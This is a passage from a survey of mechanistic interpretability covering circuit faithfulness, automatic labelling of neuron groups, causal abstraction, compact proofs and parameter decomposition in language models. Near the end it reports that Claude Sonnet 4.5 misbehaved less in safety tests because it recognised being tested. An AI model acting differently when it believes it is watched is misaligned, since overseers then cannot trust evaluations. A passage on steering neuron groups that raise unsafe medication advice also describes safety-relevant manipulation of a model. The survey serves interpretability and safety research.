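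Faithfulness on a single prompt can be erratic simply because the formula divides by the difference between the full model's scores on the original and altered prompts, which may be small. For one marketing question, the score was the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The full model scored −0.04 on the question and −0.16 on the altered version, a difference of just 0.12, so a circuit that scored 0.10 had a faithfulness of 2.15. Wu and colleagues likewise attribute most cases where a circuit seems to do terribly on a prompt to the formula, since the model's own behaviour is often weak on those prompts.

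Wu and Barez suggest a bounded score, which they derive from a distance that MIB uses:

1 − min(|full model − circuit| / |full model − altered prompt|, 1)

The bounded score is 1 when the circuit's score matches the model's, and 0 when the circuit's score is at least as far from the model's as the model's own score on the altered prompt is. The marketing question gets 0. The six-part circuit still gets 0.6. Gao and Gao's 189-head circuit would get 0 if we used the run with no heads as the baseline, while their 79-head circuit would get about 0.5 on rare-word labels. The bounded score is more stable, but it gives 0 both to a circuit that overshoots and to one that fails completely. Researchers who report it should also report the two raw scores.

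This suggests several additions to the average of 0.96 for arithmetic in Llama3-8B. Researchers could plot the logit difference against the number of neurons, with the same curve for random neurons, and say which prompts supplied the replacement values. They could also report results separately for prompts that depend on different heuristics, because an average over all sums can hide a group on which the circuit fails. The most informative addition would be a second search that avoids the first 3,200 neurons. If it found another set that worked equally well, Nikankin and colleagues' labels would describe one of several sufficient sets. If it failed, the first set could still be incomplete, as in the ten-part model, where the four parts left after the first six are too few. To test completeness, researchers would still need to remove the same neurons from the circuit and the model and compare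 what was left.

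## Grouping and labelling hundreds of parts automatically

Nikankin and colleagues labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons they studied for each arithmetic operator, but nobody can take in thousands of labels at once. Researchers who work with attribution graphs usually shorten the list by sorting features into groups called supernodes and naming each one. They have mostly done this by hand, reading the texts on which each feature is most active and the tokens it promotes, then grouping features that seem to do the same job. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that this takes one to two hours per graph.

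Grouping neurons by hand can leave out much of a circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced the answer to 257 neurons. They picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful, sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and left the other 234 out of their diagram. Steering a group (scaling its activations up or down) changed the model's top answer for five of the six. The groups match those Lindsey and colleagues had found in a Claude model, but a researcher who knows the earlier result will naturally find neurons about Texas meaningful.

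The evidence people read to label a feature can also mislead them. Text examples highlight the token where the feature is active, and the logit lens estimates which tokens the feature promotes at that position, but a feature can respond to a much earlier word or affect a much later prediction. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, call this locality bias. They sampled 128 MLP neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

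### Neurons or learned features

Many researchers trace circuits through learned features because they expect a circuit of neurons to be too large. Arora and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features. They used sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next verb should be "have" instead of "has", and measured the logit difference between the two verb forms on 40 unseen pairs for each of four sentence patterns.

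Two changes made the neurons competitive. The first was to use the neurons' activations, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of an MLP layer's output vector, each of which mixes many neurons. The second was to estimate each neuron's importance with relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the gradient of the score. RelP calculates the gradient in a simplified model that holds each nonlinear step at the value it took on that prompt. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals. If signals of 3 and 4 multiply to 12, activation times gradient credits each with 12, or 24 in total. Halving the gradient credits each with 6, which adds up to 12.

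With both changes, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness, and removing them left almost none of the behaviour. The sparse autoencoders did about as well. However, the score compares two verb forms, so the 200 neurons account only for the choice between singular and plural. The connections between neurons are much less sparse, and Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 of them to build a circuit that passed 80% faithfulness.

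### Three ways to form groups

ADAG, which the same researchers built on top of this tracing method, groups neurons over a whole set of prompts:

1. Trace each prompt with RelP and keep the neurons that account for at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits.
2. Calculate an attribution profile for each neuron on each prompt. The profile consists of two lists, both based on gradients: how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron adds to each of the five logits.
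3. Compare every pair of neurons on the prompts where both appear. If a is the cosine similarity of their input lists and c that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero, their similarity is 2ac/(a + c), averaged over those prompts.
4. Sort the neurons with spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links in a network and cuts it where the links are weak. The researchers choose the number of groups.
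5. Have one language model, the explainer, write several descriptions of each group from its average profile. Another, the simulator, sees only a description and predicts the numbers in the profile. ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real numbers.

The formula in step 3 separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. If a is 0.9 and the output lists have a similarity of −0.3, an ordinary average gives 0.3, but the formula gives 0. In 64 groups from questions about state capitals, 0.0% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the logits, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a standard clustering method.

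The groups are not sharply distinct, though. The silhouette score compares a neuron's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.19 for 64 groups and 0.07 for 16, so many neurons were almost as similar to another group as to their own.

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method on transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five text examples and the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. It then reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes supernodes. Next, it assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, then merges or drops supernodes. The method can leave a feature ungrouped, whereas ADAG puts every neuron in some group. A graph with about 80 features costs 3 to 6 cents, and one with about 585 costs 61 cents.

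In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) instead test each feature on four or five extra prompts, called probes, which a language model writes about the concepts in the original prompt. Fixed rules then assign the feature one of four roles. For example, one feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B peaks at "is" on the Dallas prompt. On the probes it peaks at "is", "the" or "as", whichever comes just before "capital", so the rules name it "Say (capital)" rather than treating it as a detector for "is". Anyone can trace a label back to the threshold that produced it, but the researchers tuned the thresholds on pilot circuits.

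### What each score tests

A label can be accurate in one sense and useless in another. The table shows which tests each study ran on its groups:

| Test | Arora and colleagues (ADAG) | Patel and colleagues | Birardi and Paulo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label fits the descriptions of the group's members | no | yes | no |
| The label predicts what activates the group | yes, through input attributions | yes, on text examples | no |
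| Steering the group changes the output | yes | yes, for the intermediate step | yes, against random groups |
| The labelled groups together predict answers to new inputs | no | no | no |

For the Dallas prompt, Arora and colleagues had an expert describe eight hand-made groups, then scored the expert's and the explainer's descriptions with the same simulator. For the input lists, the average correlation was 0.779 for the expert and 0.774 for the explainer. For the output lists, it was 0.648 for the expert and 0.812 for the explainer. But the explainer's figures are for the best of 20 attempts, chosen by that same score, so the comparison favours the explainer.

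ADAG's short final labels can also change. One list in the paper calls group 0 "western state capitals" and another calls it "Montana capitals".

Patel and colleagues compared their automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. A language model read a group's description and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to the group. It succeeded 80.8% of the time for the automatic groups when the pipeline used the top 50 features, 66.6% for the human groups and 22.1% for random groups. This test favours the automatic groups because the pipeline formed them by comparing feature descriptions, while people may group features by position or function. When the model had to recognise texts that activate a group, it scored almost the same for the automatic and human groups (81.7% and 81.8%).

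Labels can score well without explaining how a model computes its answer. When Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts, another language model judged that only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes had labels that named an arithmetic mechanism. Most labels named tokens in the prompt, such as "plus signs", or were as vague as "year digits". On 20 of these graphs, the judge matched features to groups 87% of the time. The labels were coherent, but they did not reveal the separate paths for a sum's rough size and its last digit that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude.

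Part of the problem may be the evidence used for the descriptions. In texts from a general collection, a feature appears near dates and prices, whereas Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature over 10,000 sums. Gemma 2, which writes one digit at a time, may also have less to compute at the equals sign than Claude.

The choice of parts also affects how many the method can group. On 100 questions about capitals, it grouped 60.2% of transcoder features but only 21.6% of MLP neurons, so a small circuit of neurons can still be hard to label.

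### Steering the groups

On those 100 questions, the model must identify a city's state or country before naming the capital. Patel and colleagues found a supernode for this intermediate step in 97 cases. In two others, the pipeline had missed relevant features, and in one the pruned graph contained none. The grouping model was given the prompt and the likely answers, so it could have inferred "Texas" from "Dallas" and "Austin". Steering is better evidence that the groups are real, because suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer and amplifying them raised it.

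Automatic labels also make it possible to search for unusual graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, used a language model to choose ten for people to read, and found two interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the prompt never mentions water. This example is more a lead for further experiments than a finding.

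ADAG's groups often behaved as their labels suggest. With no intervention, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Removing the group "capital city first token" by setting it to zero made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%. Removing "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Arora and colleagues removed 25 groups one at a time on this prompt, and only removing "capital city first token" changed the top answer.

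The labels were less reliable for a prompt that sometimes makes Llama give unsafe advice about pills. Without steering, 28% of the replies were unsafe. Removing "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as its label suggests, although a fifth of the replies became incoherent. But contrary to what their labels suggest, removing "medication safety deflection" made all 50 replies safe, and doubling "safety refusal trigger" raised the unsafe share to 66%. A label can summarise the words that activate a group and still be wrong about how the group affects the answer.

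Birardi and Paulo ran the most controlled steering test. To make the model answer "Austin" to a question about another state, they suppressed that state's groups and amplified the groups from the Dallas prompt. This worked for 40 of 49 states when the Dallas groups were made automatically and for 38 when a person made them. Shuffling the labels on the person's features reduced the number to 0, so it matters which features go under which label. Amplifying the most influential features without labels worked for at most 6 states. With the person's groups, however, they amplified only 4 features per attempt on average, compared with about 97 for the automatic groups.

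Over all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, the swap succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features. Both figures take the best of several attempts at different steering strengths. For the labelled groups, the attempts also used different combinations of groups. With all three groups (city, state and capital) at the default strength, the swap succeeded 31.5% of the time. Adding the city group often made swaps work less well, perhaps because it represents what the model has read more than what it should answer. In one failed swap, the Kansas groups produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka. All four of Birardi and Paulo's datasets test two-step recall of facts, so the success rates may not carry over to arithmetic.

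### The groups for 18 + 24

Arora and colleagues also ran ADAG on 10,000 sums in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 256 groups, and examined 57 of the groups on 18 + 24. They interpret the result as the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described. Some groups look like familiar rules. One is active when the sum is even, and removing it raised the probabilities of the wrong answers 41 and 43 from almost nothing to 2.8% and 1.5%. This group resembles the pair of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that, according to Feucht and colleagues, distinguish neighbouring sums.

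The group labelled "sums near 42" is active when the sum is near 40 or near 140, as one would expect from a wave of period 100, but its label mentions only the peak near 40. Removing the group did not make 42 less likely. The effect of the group labelled "first operand echo" contradicts its label. Removing this group raised the probability that the model would repeat 18 from about 7% to 24.4%, and doubling it lowered the probability to 0.3%.

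Removing or doubling any single group never changed the top answer, and the probability of 42 never fell below 70%. We would expect this if many groups each add a little support, but an algorithm with backup routes could produce the same result.

Nobody has tested whether ADAG's labels would let a person predict the answer to a sum. The 57 labels for 18 + 24 include "sums near 83", "first operand 86" and "correct diverse addition". A reader would also need to know how strongly each group acts on each sum. Arora and colleagues tested their verb circuits on unseen sentences, but they used the neurons' real activations, so the test did not depend on any label. A comparable test for labels would replace each group's activation with the value its label predicts, then check whether the model still adds correctly.

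## Summarising many parts as a program, a proof or a shorter description

Besides labelling a group of neurons, which leaves every neuron in place, researchers can replace the neurons, or the weights behind them, with something shorter and measure how much worse the replacement performs. The replacement can be a program with a few variables, a proof about the network's accuracy, or a set of simple pieces that add up to the weights.

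### Testing a program by swapping its variables

Causal abstraction tests whether a network works the same way as a program by swapping one of the program's variables between two runs, as Feucht and colleagues did in Llama with distributed alignment search. Suppose a program adds X, Y and Z by calculating P = X + Y and then P + Z. For 2 + 3 + 4, P is 5 and the output is 9. For 6 + 2 + 1, P is 8. Putting the second P into the first calculation changes the program's output to 8 + 4 = 12. If the network works the same way, moving the activations that hold P from the second run into the first should make it output 12 as well. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the program and the network give the same output.

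A single program scores badly when the network treats different inputs differently. Suppose a network adds X and Y first on 70% of inputs, and Y and Z first on the rest. Swapping the value of X + Y between two inputs works only if both belong to the first group, which happens for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs. The program therefore scores about 49% even though it describes 70% of inputs perfectly, and those inputs can't be identified from the score.

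One early response, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), was to search for the largest set of inputs on which every swap works. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap breaks the match. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, they instead divide the inputs among several programs.

One study fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10 (1,000 possible inputs). The researchers then tested seven programs, each with one intermediate variable: one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. At layer 11, only the full sum worked. In between, every program except the full sum was only partly accurate. Among the sums of two numbers, X + Y did best, probably because the model has access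 to X when it processes Y, but not yet to Z.

The full sum worked perfectly at every layer, but this says nothing about the steps, because swapping everything that determines the answer always changes the answer. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial program and use it for inputs that they can't explain. They assign the other inputs as follows:

1. For each program, test the swaps between all pairs of inputs and score each pair 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the swap works in neither direction, one or both.
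2. Starting with the inputs whose swaps work most often, build the largest set on which the program's average score stays above a threshold, such as 0.9.
3. Give the largest of these sets to its program, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
4. Give whatever remains to the trivial program.

The share of inputs not assigned to the trivial program measures the explanation's strength. At layer 7, combinations covered more inputs than single programs when the threshold was 0.9 or higher, but single programs did just as well at 0.8. On a second task with 64 true-or-false formulas, single programs covered at most half of the inputs at a threshold of 1, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

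These gains are partly built into the method, because the algorithm picks each program's inputs after seeing which swaps worked. The inputs in a set may have nothing in common. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate their idea with a network that adds X and Y first whenever X is at most 3, but their algorithm does not look for such rules. If no rule exists, a full explanation has to list the members of each set.

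A combined program also gives each input to exactly one procedure. This would suit a model that switches between methods, but not a bag of heuristics, where many rules act on the same sum.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Ablation experiments depend on the values that researchers put in place of the missing parts. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this choice by assuming the worst possible values. Each of their proofs combines a computation that takes a network's weights and returns a number with a general argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The length of a proof is roughly the time the computation takes. A proof based on a wrong explanation still gives a valid bound, but one that is well below the true accuracy or slow to compute. *Evaluating Explanations*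 (2025) therefore presents such proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other methods.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers with one attention head and no MLP layer to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to into the output.

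Without an explanation, proving how accurate the network is requires running it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences. The explanation allows shortcuts. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on sequences that mix them. Another shortcut relies on attention depending almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

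| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention rule | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with worst cases taken separately | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ by one piece of understanding. Suppose the correct answer's lead is the sum of two terms, which are 10 and 0 when the largest number is 40, and 0 and 10 when it is 50. The lead is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst value of each term separately guarantees a lead of only 0. If we know that the second term depends mainly on the largest number, we can move its average for each largest number into the first term before taking the worst case, which raises the guarantee to 10.

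Gross and colleagues also estimated how many free parameters each proof leaves unexplained. The number fell from about a billion for the first proof in the table to about 16,000 for the second and 8,000 for the third. Among proofs of similar length, those for networks that followed the attention rule more closely gave better guarantees. For sequences of 20 numbers, running the network on every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The second kind of proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

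The proofs gave worthless guarantees when small errors had to be bounded separately. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product follows a single simple pattern very closely. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix with a simple approximation, leaving a small error in each. They didn't know how these errors interact, so they had to assume the worst combination, and the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. Multiplying the matrices out avoids this but makes the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up, and suggest accepting guarantees about typical cases instead.

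This problem should be worse for a bag of heuristics. Suppose the labels for 3,200 neurons predict each neuron's effect on a logit to within 0.01. If the errors are independent, their total is typically about 0.6, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 32.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the approach to an MLP layer, in networks that run the Pizza algorithm modulo 59. Zhong and colleagues had shown that this layer doubles the angle of the sum, but only by running every input. Yip and colleagues found that almost every one of the 512 neurons works mainly at one frequency, and that a neuron that reads the circle at an angle φ writes at the angle 2φ. The angles are spread fairly evenly, so adding up the neurons is like adding up thin rectangles to find the area under a curve. With w = 2πk/59 for frequency k, and φ running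 once round the circle, the area is

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side peaks at the correct answer. One formula and a list of angles therefore replace hundreds of neurons. The time to check the approximation grows with the number of neurons rather than with the number of inputs times the size of the layer.

The actual error of the approximation was 3% to 5%, but the quick proof could only guarantee an error below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. These bounds are still informative because they are below 100%. The proof is loose because it uses the worst-case error for each rectangle, without accounting for how overestimates partly cancel neighbouring underestimates. The formula also fits some training runs better than others. In 100 of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, every neuron's main input frequency matched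 its main output frequency.

Looking for a shorter description also uncovered a second, weaker wave in each neuron that running every input had not revealed. The Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the logits, but the Clock formula explained 98%, even though the network cannot multiply its inputs through attention. The Clock formula fit better because the second wave, usually at twice the main frequency, supports the correct answer when the two inputs are nearly opposite on the circle, where the Pizza is weak.

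### Splitting the weights

Programs and proofs start from a task that someone has chosen, while parameter decomposition starts from the weights and ordinary text. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads the input along one direction and writes along another. There can be more of these parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced one version, stochastic parameter decomposition, in 2025. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a whole language model. Training has to satisfy several conditions at once:

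- The parts must add up to the original weights. A remainder, which training keeps small, makes up any difference.
- A second network estimates how much the model needs each part at each token, from 0 to 1, and training pushes most of these estimates to 0.
- The model's output must stay nearly the same whichever of the unneeded parts the researchers switch off, fully or partly. The 2025 method tests random combinations, and the 2026 method also searches for the most damaging ones.
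- The model should need each part on as few tokens as possible.

The third condition rules out sets of parts that are only lookup tables. Someone could invent one part for every training example, declare it necessary only on that example, and reproduce the model's outputs perfectly without revealing anything about the model. Such a set fails the third condition because switching on some of the parts for other examples would ruin the output. A transcoder's training has no such condition, and Olah's transcoders did learn to memorise a common input.

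Rai, Geva and Yao's mixed dataset of sums and boxes gave a single circuit, which obscured the fact that there were two mechanisms. Parameter decomposition is less prone to this problem because it estimates, for each token separately, which parts matter. Researchers therefore don't have to assume beforehand that addition is one mechanism. If a model handled small and large sums differently, the two kinds should need different parts.

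Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts remained in use across its 24 weight matrices, and the model needed 205 of them at an average token. The original model's loss on unseen text was 2.71. With every part switched on except the remainder, the loss was 2.72. With each part scaled by how much the model supposedly needed it, the loss was 2.99, which the original model had reached after 9.4% of its training compute. Most of the increase in loss therefore comes from leaving out parts classed as unnecessary.

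The third condition also holds only up to a point. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the combination of unneeded parts that, when switched off, changed the model's predictions most. The change (where 0 means none) was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. The researchers don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a strong enough search can add up tiny, meaningless effects from thousands of inactive parts. Gross and colleagues' proofs failed for a similar reason. How much robustness is enough is still an open question.

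The method has had less success on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared it with their own method on one weight matrix from each of three models. Their method ties each part to a learned feature in the activations and trains the part to reproduce the output of its weight matrix instead of the model's final output. They gave a language model four texts on which a part was active and one text from a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

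| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57% | 22% |

The developers of a rival method ran this test on a single matrix, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues split all the matrices of their model together. The test also measures whether a part is active on similar texts, not whether it is a real mechanism. Cao and colleagues left out the condition about switching off unneeded parts in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects on their measures, so their method lacks the direct safeguard against lookup tables.

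Qwen3 8B is the largest model in either study, but only one of its matrices has been split. Cao and colleagues split all 72 matrices at once only in GPT-2 Small, where removing one pair of parts largely suppressed a known step in the circuit for John and Mary. Neither paper includes a case study of arithmetic, so nobody can yet compare these parts with the heuristics or the circles in Llama.

### Three descriptions of addition, in bits

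Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a short list of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that the field has no general measure of how simple a part is. The comparison below uses coding rules invented for illustration to count the bits (yes-or-no choices) needed to write down three descriptions of how a model adds two numbers from 0 to 99.

- **Table:** an answer for each of the 10,000 sums. There are 199 possible answers, so each entry takes 7.6 bits.
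- **Typed neurons:** the 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found for addition in Llama3-8B, with 10 bits to choose one of about 1,000 rules and 6 bits for the neuron's strength.
- **Periodic clusters:** the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, with 3 bits for the period and 6 bits each for the sum at which the neuron peaks, the direction in which it writes and its strength.

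| Description | Entries | Bits per entry | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10,000 | 7.6 | 76,400 |
| Typed neurons | 3,200 | 16 | 51,200 |
| Periodic clusters | 28 | 21 | 588 |

A fair comparison would also count the bits needed to correct each description's mistakes. When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 28 neurons in their layer, accuracy on addition fell by 8 percentage points. If the clusters get 800 of the 10,000 sums wrong, correcting each mistake takes 13.3 bits to identify the sum and 7.6 bits to give the answer. The corrections then take about 16,700 bits, nearly 30 times as many as the clusters themselves, but the total is still well below that of the table. We can't do the same calculation for the typed neurons, because Nikankin and colleagues' ablations do not show how many sums the labels alone would get right.

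The totals also leave out different things. The clusters come from one layer and depend on the rest of the model to supply the two numbers and turn the result into logits. The typed neurons cover 16 layers and come from sums of numbers up to 300. A table of those sums would need 90,601 entries and about 836,000 bits, so 51,200 bits is a much better summary than it appears to be here.

The typed list would also be shorter if its labels followed a pattern. If most of the 3,200 neurons were spokes of a few circles, each could be labelled with a period and an angle instead of one of 1,000 rules, and evenly spaced angles would not need to be listed individually.

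## What researchers conclude for interpretability

Researchers could hope to write out the procedures inside large models if the models ran on only a few. If the models run mostly on partial rules, researchers must choose between cataloguing the rules, setting most of them aside, and training models that need fewer. In work published since 2024, they disagree less about the experiments than about how much of a model anyone needs to understand.

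### Heuristics as the unit of study

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, an October 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, defends the strongest version of the idea. The post defines a heuristic as "a local, interpretable, and simple function" that a network learns from its training data, such as a lookup or an if-then rule. On this view, a network generalises by combining heuristics in ways that never occurred in training, and even a network that plans or searches would do so using heuristics.

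The author therefore wants researchers to study heuristics instead of features. Many people who train sparse autoencoders want features that cannot be divided further, and they worry when an autoencoder learns one feature for red triangles rather than one for red and one for triangles. The author thinks this hardly matters if a person can understand the rule that uses the combined feature.

The post describes three degrees of success. A weak victory would be a list of the heuristics the model uses on one input, perhaps a thousand to a million, from which researchers could reconstruct the output. A medium victory would cover a whole task, and a strong victory would cover the whole model. The author accepts several different explanations of the same output, as long as each is faithful, complete, minimal and comprehensible. These criteria are still hard to meet. Even the GPT-2 circuit for John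 and Mary proved far from complete when its discoverers searched for the worst cases.

The author said the main weakness is that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable, because almost any computation can be broken down into heuristics if their number is unlimited. In defence, the author argued that the heuristics should be understandable to people, which experiments could refute. One commenter replied that this doesn't follow, since logic gates are easy to understand but a computer made of them is not. The commenter suggested limits that would give the hypothesis content, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five earlier ones and pass on at most 30 bits. The author preferred to wait for more experiments before adding such limits.

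The commenter is right that the hypothesis needs them. If each neuron counts as one heuristic, the evidence already looks bad for a limit of five, since Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to explain Llama's choice between two verb forms.

Another commenter cited a study in which GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model did especially well at a shift of 13, the most common in ordinary text, as one would expect if it had learned rules for familiar cases. But it also did better on short shifts than on long ones, which the commenter took as a sign of a step-by-step procedure that sometimes makes errors. The post's author replied that the model would get the same result if it had a rule for moving one letter forward and could repeat it only a limited number of times. The commenter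 accepted this but pointed out that people often assume heuristics can't generalise, and a rule like this would.

The author also warns of a streetlight effect. Simple rules are easier to find than complicated structures, so researchers will find more of them whether or not they account for most of the model's behavior.

### Automation and changes to training

In a November 2025 talk, *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Yonatan Belinkov, who co-wrote *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, described the bag of heuristics as something between memorisation and generalisation, and suggested that the same may be true of language models beyond arithmetic. He conceded that interpretability has so far dealt with simple tasks and small models, takes a lot of work, and has not fixed mistakes such as a model's claim that half a decade is 2.5 years. He called for automation, AI agents that do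 the research, better algorithms and better evaluation.

The argument for automation is that people cannot inspect thousands of neurons for every task. But so far automatic labels, such as Patel and colleagues' labels for addition, have been better at grouping similar parts than at explaining what those parts compute. Evaluation therefore has to improve first, or automation will mostly produce more labels with the same weakness.

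Nikankin and colleagues suspect that better mathematics requires "fundamental changes to training and architectures", since steering cannot supply an algorithm that a finished model lacks. This argument applies only when the algorithm is missing. Rai and colleagues repaired GPT-2-XL's closing of parentheses by amplifying a few attention heads, but did not repair its addition this way. Models that fail to count a zebra's legs in a picture use different components for images and text. Belinkov's group narrowed the gap between the two with simple interventions while the model was running. In Llama-3.1-8B, most wrong answers about months came after a correct addition, so a repair might work there too.

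The best support for changing training comes from Fu and colleagues, whose networks learned orderly representations of numbers only when the training sums were long enough. Goodfire's *Intentional design* goes further, proposing to use interpretability to steer training as it happens. Goodfire is building a business on this approach, so its optimistic claims need independent confirmation.

### The case against compact explanations

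In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that mechanistic interpretability can succeed at all. They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. Their best argument is that an explanation short enough for people to use must leave out unusual cases, which are often where a system becomes dangerous. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but people can only work with an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph were enough, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same job.

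Researchers also point to earlier interpretability work. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

The argument about length is strong against a single explanation of a whole model, but weaker against explanations of particular behaviours. Under the invented coding rules used above, describing the 28 periodic neurons in Llama took far less than a kilobyte, and correcting the description's mistakes brought the total to about two kilobytes. Even for sums of two numbers below 100, then, the exceptions take up most of the length, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict. But nobody has to memorise the exceptions, because a computer can store them. A person can then look for patterns in them, such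 as a concentration of errors on sums of two large numbers.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also object that researchers only assume that models have reasoning steps a person could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption explicitly in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and defend the view that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. The evidence favours different sides for different behaviours. People can follow how Llama uses clusters to add, but Google DeepMind's researchers found little to explain in how Pythia-2.8b looks up athletes' sports. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks the sceptics underrate recent work and writes that the number of success stories is rising fast.

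Hendrycks and Hiscott propose starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, and using them to control a model directly. This approach overlaps with the study of individual neurons. Feucht and colleagues first found directions in Llama's activations that carried the sum, which are patterns of this kind, and then used them to find the 28 neurons.

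### Partial explanations judged by their use

Neel Nanda, who led the work on grokked modular addition, now leads a Google DeepMind team that has given up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, recommends choosing a problem that matters for safety and measuring progress on a related concrete test, called a proxy task.

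Google DeepMind's team takes its main example from Anthropic. In tests for harmful behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not provide a better one. They did not need to know how the model recognises a test. The intervention could have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it, but Google DeepMind's team doubts that it did.

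In a footnote, the team describes networks as having some legible structure and "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics that also matter for performance". They attribute the field's successes to the legible part, and are willing to ignore the rest or bound its effects. Elimadi's results for GPT-2 Small fit this description, since most of the circuit's edges were needed only for the last few points of faithfulness.

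Bounding the effects of the tail may be difficult, however, since Gross and colleagues had to allow for many small errors in their proofs. Ignoring the tail is also risky if dangerous behaviour depends on rare cases, as Hendrycks and Hiscott expect. The team argues that complete understanding is out of reach for now, so researchers should find out what partial understanding can achieve. The obstacles they name include the errors that remain when sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, and the tendency of other components to take over when researchers ablate one.

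The team also does not recommend toy networks or very small language models such as GPT-2 Small for open-ended exploration, because findings there may be quirks that do not carry over to the most capable models. This concern applies to much of the evidence for clean algorithms and a good deal of the evidence on circuits.

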